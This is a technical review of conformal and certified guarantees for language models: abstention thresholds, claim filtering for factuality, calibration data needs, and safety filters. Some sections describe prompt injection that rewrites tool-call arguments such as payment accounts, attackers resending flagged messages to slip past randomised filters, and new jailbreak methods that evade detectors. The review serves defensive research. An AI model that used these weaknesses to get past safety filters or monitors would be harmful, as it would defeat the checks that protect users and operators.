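In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Each model gave an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, and handed the question to a human if its confidence was below a threshold. Shen set the threshold using 200 calibration questions per benchmark and the Clopper–Pearson bound, dividing δ = 0.05 by the number of distinct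 confidence values.

With a 20% limit on selective risk, three of the 22 model-benchmark pairs received a certificate. Qwen2.5-14B could answer 99.8% of ARC questions and 43.6% of TruthfulQA questions, and Qwen2.5-7B could answer 93.3% of ARC questions. With a 10% limit, no pair did.

Shen defends this result by arguing that a system that always returns a threshold may lead to deploying a model that shouldn't act alone, whereas refusing to return one reveals the weakness and leaves the decision to a human. The argument is convincing for most of these models. In 21 of the 22 pairs, the model was wrong more than 10% of the time if it answered everything, so it would have had to abstain on some questions. Its stated confidence was little help in choosing which ones. The AUC for telling wrong answers from right ones ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance, and the typical stated confidence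 was at least 80% even for models that did no better than guessing.

The remaining pair, Qwen2.5-14B on ARC, is a counterexample. The model got only 8.2% of the test questions wrong, so it could have answered all of them within a 10% limit. Shen acknowledges that using 200 calibration questions restricts what the method can certify. With 20 candidate thresholds, a model that answers all 200 questions can be certified at 10% only if it gets at most eight (4%) wrong. A model with an 8.2% error rate would get about 16 wrong on average.

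Even at the 20% limit, Gemma3-12B received no certificate, although it was wrong on 10.8% of the ARC test questions. Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on 12.1% and did receive one. Gemma was therefore not too weak for a 20% limit, and the difference could come from the calibration draw or from the number of confidence values each model used.

An operator can often tell whether certification failed because of a weak model or too little data by comparing the measured error rate, μ, with the limit, α. If μ is well above α and the score barely ranks the answers, refusing to certify is correct and more labels won't change that. If μ is below α, the model already meets the limit, and the operator needs more calibration data or a tighter statistical bound. If μ is above α but the score is useful, the diagnosis depends on whether the minimum abstention rate leaves enough answers to be worth having.

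Refusal also helps only if the user can get a better answer elsewhere. Shen's design passes unanswered questions to a human, so refusal is a safe default if a competent person is available. But Shen also cites devices without an internet connection as a reason to use small models, and someone relying on such a device may have nobody else to ask.

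## How much of an answer survives guaranteed claim filtering?

Claim deletion should waste less than abstention because it removes only the doubtful details, while abstention discards the whole answer even if only one detail is doubtful. The guarantee for claim deletion, which Mohri and Hashimoto call conformal factuality, is that with probability at least 1 − α, a filtered reply contains no false claim. In published tests with a 90% target (α = 10%), filters kept from about 20% to about 90% of the claims.

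### Five claims and a threshold

In Mohri and Hashimoto's best-performing version, GPT-4 writes a reply, splits it into claims, and writes five alternative replies to the same prompt. A claim's score rises with the number of alternatives that support it. The filter deletes the low-scoring claims, and GPT-4 merges the rest back into prose.

Suppose a short reply about Marie Curie contains these claims:

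| Claim | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.95 | Yes |
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.90 | Yes |
| She co-discovered polonium | 0.80 | Yes |
| She was born in 1869 | 0.60 | No (1867) |
| She died in 1934 | 0.50 | Yes |

The filter keeps claims that score above a threshold. For the Curie reply, the lowest safe threshold is 0.60, the score of its false claim about the birth year. That threshold also removes one true claim, the year of death. With 99 calibration replies and α = 10%, the filter uses the 90th smallest of their lowest safe thresholds. If that is 0.85, the Curie reply keeps two of its four true claims. If it is 0.55, the wrong birth year stays in and the reply counts as a failure.

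At 0.95 the filter deletes everything, and the empty reply counts as a success. The proof relies on this convention because it requires every reply to pass at some threshold.

### The most confident mistakes set the threshold

If the false birth year had scored 0.93, the safe threshold would have been 0.93, and the filter would have deleted three true claims along with the false one, keeping only the claim about the Nobel Prizes. Calibration sets a single threshold for all replies. With 99 calibration replies and α = 5%, that threshold is the fifth-highest safe threshold, so a handful of replies with high-scoring false claims determine how much the filter deletes from all the others.

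The requirement is harder to meet for longer replies. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being true, a reply with five claims has a 90% chance of being free of errors, but a reply with 20 claims has only a 67% chance.

Mohri and Hashimoto got fairly good results on GPT-4's replies to 50 prompts from each of three datasets, which they labelled by hand. On biographies, only about a quarter of the unfiltered replies were entirely true. Filtering raised that share to 80% and kept around half of the claims. On mathematics problems, removing roughly 10% of the claims raised the share from about 75% to 90%. A filtered biography of the journalist Michael Valpy lost his date and place of birth and a sentence about award nominations, but it kept the details of his career, which most readers would probably want.

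Results have been much worse with other models and scores at the same 80% target. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) filtered long replies from Mistral 7B and Gemma-3 12B, using a score based on the models' token probabilities. The standard method removed about 82% of the correct claims from Mistral's replies and 81% from Gemma's. On average, fewer than five claims per reply survived; the paper's figures imply there were more than 20 before filtering. Varying the threshold by prompt made the error rate more even across topics but saved hardly any more correct claims.

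### Filtering answers based on retrieved documents

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a language model documents to answer from, which should leave fewer false claims to delete. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested filtering on a system that searches up to three times and uses what it has found to write the next query. They took 60 questions from each of three benchmarks and split each set 100 times into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. A language model checked whether each claim was supported.

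Without filtering, 55.6% to 76.0% of answers were fully supported, depending on the model and benchmark. The table shows what was left after filtering. An answer is non-empty if it keeps at least one claim.

| Model and benchmark | Claims kept, 90% target | Non-empty, 90% target | Claims kept, 95% target | Non-empty, 95% target | Non-empty answers fully supported, 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
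| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 32% | 61% | 8% | 22% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 41% | 67% | 15% | 32% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 41% | 63% | 28% | 51% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 28% | 52% | 5% | 11% | 78% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 20% | 32% | 4% | 10% | 72% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 60% | 78% | 31% | 48% | 95% |

The guarantee held on average in every row at the 95% target. For GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, 96.4% of filtered answers contained no unsupported claim, but 90.3% were empty, so only about 6% of the questions got a non-empty, fully supported answer.

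On Natural Questions, blanking whole answers at random would have kept more claims than the filter did. At least 55.6% of the unfiltered answers were fully supported, so an operator could have left a random 8% of them untouched, blanked the rest, and had the same 3.6% failure rate. That would have kept 8% of the claims, compared with the filter's 4%. At the 90% target, random blanking would have kept at least 22%, compared with the filter's 20%. The method can work, since on TriviaQA the filter kept far more than random blanking could have. But GPT-4o-mini's scores seem to have been nearly useless on Natural Questions.

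The scoring formula may explain this. For each retrieved document, it multiplies the document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim, and the claim's score is the highest such product. The score measures whether a claim is on topic, not whether the document supports it. A passage that gives Curie's birth year as 1867 would probably be almost as similar to the claim that she was born in 1869 as to the correct claim.

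A stronger model didn't solve the problem. In a follow-up, *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) let the model decide when to search again and compared GPT-6 Luna with Llama 3.1 8B. At the 95% target, 17% to 60% of answers were non-empty and 11% to 43% of claims survived. On HotpotQA, 81% of GPT-6 Luna's unfiltered answers were fully supported, compared with 71% of Llama's, yet after filtering GPT-6 Luna had slightly fewer non-empty answers (36% against 39%). The same was true on the other two benchmarks. Each model judged its own claims, so the comparison is rough. The result makes sense if the threshold depends on how highly the worst mistakes score, since making fewer mistakes then helps little unless the remaining ones also score lower.

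In the same experiment, a single high-scoring unsupported claim in the calibration data can greatly reduce how many answers survive filtering. The threshold depends on the score of the highest-scoring unsupported claim in each of 30 calibration answers. A 92.5% target sets the threshold at the second-highest of these scores, and a 95% target sets it at the highest. For GPT-6 Luna on HotpotQA, moving from the second-highest score to the highest cut the share of non-empty answers from 67% to 36%. The resulting guarantee was also stricter than the 95% target, because using the highest of 30 scores gives a guarantee of 30/31, or 96.8%.

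### Measuring what is left

An answer can also be useless without being empty. Suppose a user asks when the first London Underground line opened, and the filter leaves only the claim that the Underground is a railway in London. That answer is true, but it doesn't help. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, argue that standard factuality scores reward both empty answers and generic ones like this. They propose four measures to report alongside factuality:

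- The non-empty rate is the share of answers that keep at least one claim.
- Non-vacuous factuality is the share of non-empty answers in which every claim is true.
- Sufficient correctness is the share of all answers that contain enough correct information to answer the question.
- Conditional sufficient correctness counts only the questions for which the unfiltered answer was sufficient, and gives the share that are still sufficient after filtering.

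The Underground answer passes the first two measures but fails sufficient correctness. The conditional version of sufficient correctness counts only answers that were sufficient before filtering, so it doesn't blame the filter for answers that were already inadequate. If 60 of 100 unfiltered answers are sufficient and 30 remain so after filtering, sufficient correctness is 30% and the conditional version is 50%.

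Both figures have the same numerator, and the conditional one has a smaller or equal denominator, so it can never be lower. Chen and colleagues found that it was consistently higher for Llama models and take this as a sign that filtering largely preserves useful content, but the difference isn't good evidence for that. The relevant measure is how close the conditional figure comes to 100%.

The tests covered biographies, mathematics problems and search questions, and the model always had a reference text that contained or implied the answer. Even so, the filters kept few of the true claims at strict targets, whichever score they used. Larger scoring models weren't reliably better. On biographies, a small model trained to judge whether a text implies a claim matched or beat the language models tested, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

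Two further tests calibrated the filter on different data from the replies it was used on. In the first, Chen and colleagues calibrated on 50 GPT-4 replies from Mohri and Hashimoto's data and then filtered replies from smaller models. Factuality often fell below the target, most clearly on mathematics. Some scores still met the target with one model, but using them deleted many more true claims, and the same scores missed the target with another model.

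In the second test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims with distractors, false statements that GPT-5-nano wrote to resemble a model's own mistakes. Factuality dropped sharply. Adding distractors to the calibration set at the same rate restored factuality and made the guarantee valid again, but the filter became much less useful because it left many more answers empty. This is consistent with the five-claim example, since a convincing distractor is a false claim with a high score.

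### When later steps need earlier ones

Deleting a sentence from a biography usually leaves the rest understandable, but steps in a calculation depend on one another. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* gives an example in which a model solves for two unknowns using the slope of a line. The ordinary filter correctly removed a mistake near the end. It also removed the second of two expressions for the slope but kept the next step, which sets the two expressions equal. Every remaining step was true, but a reader could no longer follow the argument.

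The paper therefore requires coherent factuality, meaning that each remaining step must follow from the steps before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. The filter works as follows:

1. GPT-4o draws a graph of which steps each step depends on.
2. At each possible threshold, the filter deletes the steps that look too risky, and then every step that depends on a deleted one.
3. Calibration finds the thresholds at which the remaining steps are coherent and correct, and applies the usual conformal rule to them.

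Even under this stricter requirement, the filter kept close to 80% of the claims on the mathematics problems at 90% factuality and nearly 90% at 85%, much higher shares than in the retrieval studies. The score again came from agreement among alternative replies, which may explain much of the difference, although the tasks differ too.

An output can keep most of its claims and still lack the final answer. At α = 10%, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same as with the ordinary filter. The other 36% were correct partial solutions, which can be useful to a student but are less useful to someone who only wants the answer.

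The researchers also gave the filtered steps back to the model and asked it to complete the solution. Without these steps, 28% of its solutions contained an error. The error rate fell to 10% with coherent steps filtered at α = 5%, but only to 26% with steps from the ordinary filter. The conformal guarantee no longer covers the completed solutions, because the model adds new claims after the filter has run, and even the 10% error rate was twice the 5% that the operator had chosen.

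*Though Language Models Err While They Strive (2026)* objects that the method assumes knowledge of the true logical dependencies, which may be unavailable in practice. This is only partly right, because the guarantee holds for any graph if people check the coherence of the filtered calibration outputs directly. The guarantee can fail if annotators save time by trusting the graph, and a bad graph can also cause the filter to delete steps needlessly. The researchers checked ten graphs from each of two models. All ten from GPT-4o met their definition, but only four from Llama-3.1-70B did. GPT-4o also had trouble with longer solutions, and its graphs for biographies made no sense.

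### Allowing some false claims

An operator can keep more text by tolerating a few errors. Mohri and Hashimoto relax the guarantee so that, with probability at least 1 − α, at least a chosen fraction of the remaining claims is true. They tried 70% for biographies, 90% for search questions and 80% for mathematics. The filter deleted less, but they describe the gains as small. Short replies are one likely reason. If fewer than ten claims remain, a single false one breaks a 90% requirement, so every claim must still be true, as under the original rule.

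A filter would keep more claims if it limited the average share of false ones. In Rehman and Yeh's follow-up, a target of 95% of answers with no false claims left Llama with 27% of its claims on HotpotQA. At an 85% target, it kept 69%, and about 94.5% of those were supported. An operator who only wanted roughly 95% of claims to be right could therefore have kept more than twice as many. This looser goal doesn't make up for a poor score, though. On Natural Questions, the filter deleted 89% of GPT-6 Luna's claims, and only about 90% of the rest were supported.

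Conformal risk control can't directly bound the average share of remaining claims that are unsupported because this share, like selective risk, can rise as the filter gets stricter. In the multi-hop study, it rose from 11% at the 80% target to 15% at the 95% target for GPT-4o-mini on HotpotQA.

Dividing the number of false claims left by the number of claims in the original reply fixes the problem, but a bound on this ratio is a weaker guarantee. If a reply starts with 20 claims and ends with two, one of them false, the ratio is 5%, although half of what the user reads is wrong. A model could also lower the ratio by padding replies with obvious truths. Making a doubtful claim less specific instead of deleting it keeps some of the information that would otherwise be lost. For example, "born in the 1860s" would still tell a reader something about Marie Curie.

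## How much data and how good a score does a strict bound need?

Rehman and Yeh calibrated their claim filters on 30 answers at a time. With so few, no conformal rule can guarantee an error rate below 1/31, or 3.2%, unless the filter deletes everything. This minimum depends only on the number of calibration answers, so a better detector doesn't lower it. But a filter with plenty of data can still be useless if its score ranks items badly or takes too few distinct values.

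### The smallest usable calibration sets

Conformal risk control adds 1 to the total loss on the n calibration examples and divides by n + 1. A filter that makes no errors on those examples therefore has an adjusted risk of 1/(n + 1), which is within the risk limit α only if n is at least 1/α − 1.

A high-probability guarantee needs more. If a filter's true error rate is α, it gets through n independent examples without an error with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. An error-free run is convincing only if this probability is at most δ, so

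n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

*Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) uses this formula to plan tests of when a simple model can safely replace a complex one. At δ = 0.05, the formula gives roughly 3/α.

| Level α | Average guarantee | High probability, δ = 0.05 | The same, with 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 57 |
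| 5% | 19 | 59 | 117 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 597 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 | 5,989 |

The last column uses δ/20 in place of δ. In the certified prompt search by Jawad and colleagues, which tests 20 prompts with α = δ = 0.10, this change raises the minimum from 22 attacks to 51. Deepset had enough attacks to meet that minimum, but every prompt missed too many of them to pass.

Each threshold tried also counts as a candidate. Uddin and colleagues start at the loosest threshold and accept the first that passes, without dividing δ among them. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, but that argument requires the scan to stop at its first failure, as Kotte's does. Theirs continues until a threshold passes. In their tests on tabular data with α = δ = 0.10, the error rate exceeded the limit in seven of the 34 cases that passed. They attribute this to small samples, but the extra chances to pass probably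 contributed.

A calibration set just short of the minimum size can make a filter useless. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, tested 23 language-model judges on 35 harmful instructions and 97 harmless ones, calibrating on half of the data at a time. A 5% bound on misses needs at least 19 harmful examples, but each half had only 17 or 18, so all 23 judges had to block everything.

A set with only the minimum number of harmful examples also makes the filter block more harmless traffic than a larger set would. No errors are allowed on the minimum set, so the lowest-scoring harmful example sets the threshold. In the two-normal model with d = 2, a filter that misses at most 1% of harmful traffic must block at least 63% of harmless traffic. If a high-probability guarantee is based on 299 harmful examples, the filter blocks about 79% on average. Ten times as many examples would reduce this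 to about 68%, and the remaining excess of about five points would shrink slowly with more data.

### Why harmful examples are the scarce ones

Harmless examples are easy to collect, so Bista and colleagues could test how the size of the calibration set affects BERT's email filter at a 1% level. With 100 legitimate emails, the false positive rate averaged 0.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points across calibration sets. With 1,000, the standard deviation was 0.2 points. They recommend that operators collect at least 1,000 examples and have people review everything until then.

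A bound on misses needs the same numbers of harmful examples. If 0.1% of messages are harmful, finding the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% level means labelling about three million messages. The operator can't save work by labelling only the messages the detector scores highly, because the harmful messages it misses have low scores. A calibration set without them would make the detector look much better than it is.

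### Separate bounds for separate categories

An overall bound can hold even when the filter fails most of the time on a rare category. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, study this problem in agents that act through tool calls, such as a payment call whose arguments are an account and an amount. An attacker may hide text in an email or web page to try to change these arguments. An email can reasonably influence the wording of a reply, but it shouldn't determine which account gets paid. The researchers give each argument a role, such as target, credential, command or content, and count a failure when the filter allows a value that an attacker has changed.

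If a share p of all arguments has a particular role, an overall failure rate of α allows a failure rate of up to α/p in that role. Targets, such as recipients and payment accounts, made up about 12% of arguments, so a 1% overall bound could allow failures in about 8% of targets. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, a filter with a 10% overall limit had a failure rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target.

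An operator could protect targets by lowering the overall level to 0.12%, which requires at least 833 calibration arguments. A separate 1% bound for targets requires 99 targets, and about 825 arguments would contain that many. Both need nearly the same amount of data, but with a separate bound the filter can be strict about targets and lenient about everything else.

Separate bounds work only for roles with enough examples. Each model's calibration set had at least 145 targets but only 0 to 22 credentials. With 22 credentials, the strictest possible level is 1/23, or 4.3%. The six models' sets combined had about 91 credentials, enough for a high-probability bound of about 3% but not 1%.

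The operator then has to block the rare role or pool it with others. Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands, which gave them enough data for a 1% bound. But pooling brings back the original problem on a smaller scale, because if credentials made up 5% of the pool, the bound would permit a 20% failure rate among them. The researchers saw no credential failures but acknowledge that their certificate doesn't cover credentials separately.

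High-probability bounds on several categories at once also require dividing δ among the categories. With five categories and δ = 0.05 overall, each category needs 459 examples for a 1% level, so the total is 2,295, compared with 299 for a single bound.

The role-specific bounds greatly reduced how many tasks the agents completed. In replays of recorded runs, agents with no defence completed 35.1% of tasks, and 39.7% of attacks succeeded. Role-specific thresholds stopped every attack, but agents completed only 9.9% of tasks when the filter rejected suspicious calls and 25.2% when it restored a trusted value instead. With an overall bound, they completed 27.4% and 35.0% respectively, and 6.0% of attacks succeeded. Part of the difference arises because the role limits were stricter, at 1% or 2% compared with 10% for the overall limit.

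Attackers had reached 85% to 94% of targets in the test data. These role bounds apply to joint rates, however, so they would be uninformative where attacks are rare. Rahman and colleagues note that calibrating only on attacked arguments avoids this problem, but it brings back the shortage of harmful examples.

### Bounding a whole task

Agents also need more calibration data because each task has many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that applying split conformal prediction separately at each step gives no guarantee for the whole run. Ray obtains one by dividing the permitted risk among the steps, since the chance that at least one step fails is no more than the sum of the chances for the individual steps. If the permitted risk for a 20-step task is 0.05 (δ in Ray's notation), each step gets 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Calibration then needs at least 399 harmful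 steps, compared with 19 for a one-step task.

Dividing a 5% risk limit equally among 20 steps allows a 0.25% risk at each step. If every step is dangerous and the failures are independent, the total risk is 4.9%, so the filter is only slightly stricter than the operator asked for. But if a typical run contains only one harmful proposal, the total risk is about 0.25%, and the filter is 20 times stricter than the operator asked for.

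Calibrating on whole episodes removes the division. The loss is 1 if the filter lets through any harmful step in an episode and 0 otherwise. Only the harmful step with the lowest score matters, so each episode contributes one number. A 5% level therefore needs 19 episodes, regardless of their length. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which also calibrates on complete runs, notes that the steps within a run may depend on one another as long as the runs are exchangeable.

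Someone still has to label every step of those episodes. Long tasks also remain harder to protect, because the lowest score among many harmful steps tends to be lower, which lowers the threshold and blocks more harmless steps. Recorded episodes also don't show how an agent reacts to being blocked. Ray ran 389 tasks with and without one filter. The filter prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when it was on.

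### Scores with only ten values

If a detector returns only a few distinct scores, even a large calibration set leaves few useful places to put the threshold. Bista and colleagues had 2,000 legitimate emails for calibration, about 20 times the minimum for a 1% bound. BERT returned 1,176 distinct scores, Claude Sonnet 4 returned 11 and GPT-4o returned 10. The table compares the conformal threshold with an ordinary one, chosen on validation data to flag at most 1% of legitimate email.

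| Scorer | Ordinary threshold: legitimate flagged | Bad email caught | Conformal threshold: legitimate flagged | Bad email caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |
| GPT-4o, one random run | 3.6% | 87.2% | 0.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of three random runs | 1.9% | 88.2% | 0.5% | 73.2% |

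GPT-4o had no threshold between the one that flagged 0.1% of legitimate test emails and the one that flagged 1.5%, so the filter lost about a third of its detections to avoid slightly exceeding the limit. Its chosen threshold was the same for every limit tested from 0.1% to 1%. Claude's was the same from 1% to 5%, so raising the limit fivefold would not have changed the filter.

Rescaling the scores doesn't help. Bista and colleagues tried temperature scaling and isotonic regression, two standard ways of making a model's probabilities more accurate. For both Claude and GPT-4o, the decisions were the same as with the ordinary threshold, because neither method can separate emails that have the same score.

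Breaking ties at random can separate emails with the same score. The filter flags a random share of the emails at the next score down, just enough to use up the 1% allowance. This raised GPT-4o's recall (the share of bad emails it caught) to 80.0%, but 17.2% of its decisions then depended on a random number. Two repetitions with different random numbers disagreed on 7.0% of emails. An analyst would find it hard to explain why the filter flagged one email and passed another just like it. If the filter draws a new random number each time, an attacker could also resend a flagged email until it gets through.

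Averaging three runs of GPT-4o at a non-zero temperature gives 105 distinct scores and repeatable decisions once the scores are fixed, but it triples the number of model calls. A single random run produced 33 distinct scores, more than the original ten, but caught half as many bad emails. Extra distinct scores help only if they rank the emails better near the threshold.

Language models often give coarse scores when they state their own confidence. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers when a model rated itself, and 13 when a model acted as judge. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, tested 25 combinations of model and dataset and found between one and 13 usable confidence levels. Asking ten sub-questions and combining the answers with a regression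 gave up to 282 levels, but the combined score ranked cases worse in 18 of the 25 combinations.

Even a score with many possible values can behave like a yes-or-no answer. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard model that reasons before giving a verdict and puts 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. With false positives limited to 1%, the model kept only about 10% of its recall.

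### Why ranking decides usefulness

The guarantee holds for all of these scores because calibration only counts how many examples fall on each side of a threshold. If the score is poor, the threshold has to move further before the count is low enough.

Ray also ran a test on 60 labelled tool calls with a 10% limit on misses. Every judge stayed within the limit on average. A judge with an AUC of 0.53 did so by blocking every harmless call. One with an AUC of 0.92 blocked 58% of them, and one with 0.98 blocked 3%. At a 5% limit, all three blocked every call, and so did a fourth with an AUC of 0.998, because the calibration set had too few harmful calls.

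AUC is only a rough guide, however, because it averages over all thresholds and a strict bound uses one near the extreme. Rahman and colleagues say usefulness depends mainly on detector quality, but their figures are mixed. Two scores with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.93 both interfered with about 16% of harmless arguments. In a separate test with disguised attacks, scores with AUCs of 0.74 and 0.76 interfered with 77% and 38% respectively.

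Suppose, for example, that a detector separates 95% of harmful prompts perfectly from harmless ones but can't distinguish the other 5% from harmless prompts at all. Its AUC is 0.975. To miss at most 1% of harmful prompts, it has to catch four in five of that 5%, and because it can't tell them from harmless prompts, it also blocks 80% of harmless prompts. In the two-normal model, a detector with about the same AUC blocks 25%. More calibration data would estimate the 80% more precisely but wouldn't reduce it.

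For selective risk, Uddin and colleagues derive the exact condition that a score has to meet. If a model's base risk is μ, some threshold must satisfy

(share of correct answers kept) / (share of wrong answers kept) ≥ μ(1 − α) / ((1 − μ)α).

If a model gets 20% of answers wrong, the share of correct answers the filter keeps must be at least 4.75 times the share of wrong answers it keeps to hold errors to 5% of the kept answers, and about 25 times to hold them to 1%. At the 1% limit, a filter that keeps half of the correct answers can keep only about 2% of the wrong ones. The condition has to hold at just one threshold, so a score with a mediocre AUC can still meet it if the answers it ranks highest are almost always right.

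## Does the guarantee survive new attacks, new users and wrong labels?

Every bound so far assumes that future traffic resembles the calibration set and that the labels in that set are right. More data tightens a bound only while both assumptions hold. If a new kind of jailbreak appears after calibration, a filter tuned on three million old messages may miss it as often as one tuned on three thousand.

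### Which error each change affects

Attackers who probe a filter and keep only the prompts that get through raise the miss rate. A certificate for single attempts, like CRISP's, doesn't limit that increase. The false refusal rate stays the same, since harmless users haven't changed.

New users can raise the false refusal rate. Suppose security researchers send 10% of a chatbot's harmless prompts, and the filter refuses 10% of theirs but only 0.5% of everyone else's. The overall false refusal rate is 1.45%. If the researchers' share grows to 40%, the rate rises to 4.3%, even though the filter hasn't changed. If a larger share of all traffic is harmful, the joint rate rises, but the miss rate stays the same as long as the attacks are otherwise the same.

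A model update can move any of these rates in either direction, because the new model gives different scores. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, measured this on a system that answers multiple-choice questions with a set of options. The system keeps every option that passes a threshold, and it makes an error when the set leaves out the right option. The target error rate was 10%. When they replaced a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one, a threshold based on the old model's scores gave an average error of 16.4%, while recalibrating on 100 fresh questions kept it at 9.9%. In the reverse swap, the system met its target with the old threshold but kept more options than it needed.

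Frequent recalibration raises the chance that at least one certificate is wrong. If an operator issues 100 independent certificates, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, that chance is 99.4%. Dividing the 5% among the certificates, as CPS divides δ among its prompts, reduces it to 4.9%.

A guarantee can fail even when the questions and the model stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) calibrated four open models on questions they answered alone, so that 90% of their answer sets contained the right option. Only 74% did when other agents put social pressure on the models to accept a wrong answer. When the researchers pooled the four models into one system, the figure for one group of low-confidence questions fell from 87% to 47%, while the overall figure was still 76%. Checking the incoming questions for drift would have missed this, because only the models'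 scores had changed. Setting the target at 99% eliminated the loss, but the sets included nearly every option.

### Attacks from an unknown source

Some bounds survive new attacks. Rahman and colleagues calibrated their role-specific thresholds on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tools and tested them on the fourth, with a 2% limit on failures. The thresholds met the limit in all 24 combinations of model and tool group, while a single overall threshold met it in 12. The role-specific thresholds also held when the researchers picked the successful attacks that were hardest to detect. But the underlying detector still had a weakness. When the researchers removed the attacker's exact text, a score based on overlap with that text fell from an AUC of 0.76 to 0.39, worse than chance.

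An operator can also watch for signs that an attack is new. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, compare each attack prompt with every known attack method. They measure how far the prompt's representation inside the target model lies from typical examples of a method, and compute a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts at least as far away) / (n + 1).

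A small p means the prompt is unusual for a given method. The Persist-3 detector averages −log p over the last ten prompts for each known method and takes the smallest average, which belongs to the best-fitting method. It raises an alarm if that average is too high for three steps in a row.

The tests covered eleven attack methods, with one hidden at a time. Each 1,000-prompt stream switched to the hidden method halfway through. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of the switches, and an alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm on any of 1,835 streams that stayed with one known method. Most of the missed switches were to attacks that resembled a known one. Across the eleven methods, the correlation between detection and distance from the nearest known method was 0.98.

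In a replay of recorded attacks, every prompt after an alarm went to stricter review. This helped two existing guards block 7 to 10 percentage points more of the attacks that had originally succeeded, though at least half still got through. The replayed streams contained only attacks. Like new attacks, harmless prompts would probably look unlike every known attack, so an operator would first have to separate attacks from ordinary traffic, which is what the filter is meant to do.

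### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

Online conformal methods drop the assumption of exchangeability and correct the threshold as they go. The best known is adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021. If a higher q means a more cautious filter, the update after step t is

q_{t+1} = q_t + γ(e_t − α),

where e_t is 1 if the filter made an error and 0 if it didn't, and γ sets the size of the steps. With α = 5%, an error moves the threshold 19 times as far as a correct decision moves it back, so the two balance when one decision in 20 is an error. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

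average error = α + (q_{T+1} − q_1) / (γT).

If q runs from 0 to 1 and γ is 0.01, the average after 10,000 steps is within one percentage point of α. This holds for any sequence of inputs, as long as the threshold doesn't get stuck at either end of its range.

The method controls an average over time, so a filter could miss most attacks one week and compensate by blocking nearly everything the next. The method also requires feedback on the filter's errors, so someone has to find the harmful prompts the filter let through if the goal is to control misses, or review the prompts it blocked if the goal is to control false refusals.

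Dubey and Huo tested an online method against a fixed threshold on ten-option questions. The system drew on documents held at eight sites. After 500 questions, the traffic shifted to a single subject. The last column, which isn't in the paper, gives the error rate of a random set the same size as the online method's set.

| Traffic after the shift | Fixed: options kept | Fixed: errors | Online: options kept | Online: errors | Random set: errors |
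|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 8.63 | 12.6% | 8.84 | 10.1% | 11.6% |
| Computer science | 7.71 | 23.6% | 8.54 | 10.2% | 14.6% |
| Philosophy | 5.65 | 48.6% | 8.89 | 10.7% | 11.1% |

On philosophy questions, online calibration preserved the guarantee but gave users almost no information. It kept its error rate near the 10% target by returning almost nine of the ten options, and did barely better than chance. The fixed threshold did slightly worse than a random set of the same size would have. The model was also weak before the shift. Its top choice was right only 13.2% of the time, and the fixed threshold already kept 8.63 options.

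### Sixteen transfers between datasets

Kotte tested whether abstention thresholds carry over to new data. Models calibrated on names in news articles had to find names in social media posts or Wikipedia, and models calibrated on trivia had to answer questions that people had typed into Google. With a 10% limit on selective risk, fixed thresholds broke the limit on 14 of 16 transfers. Adaptive thresholds did the same with each of seven step sizes. Where the limit held, the models answered almost nothing.

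Most of the abstention was due to the tasks themselves. Base risk on the new data ranged from 40% to 84%, so however the threshold was updated, the models had to abstain on at least a third of the inputs, and on more than 80% in the worst case.

The adaptive rule may also have moved the threshold in the wrong direction. Kotte's system answers when the score is at or above the threshold, but the update printed in the paper lowers the threshold after too many errors, which lets more answers through. Six of the 16 adaptive runs abstained on 5% of inputs or less, even though about half or more of their answers were wrong. The tests are therefore better evidence against fixed thresholds than against adaptive ones.

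Correcting the sign alone wouldn't bound selective risk, which is the error rate among cases without an abstention. The rule counts an abstention as zero error, so it controls only the joint rate, which is the share of all cases that have no abstention and end in an error.

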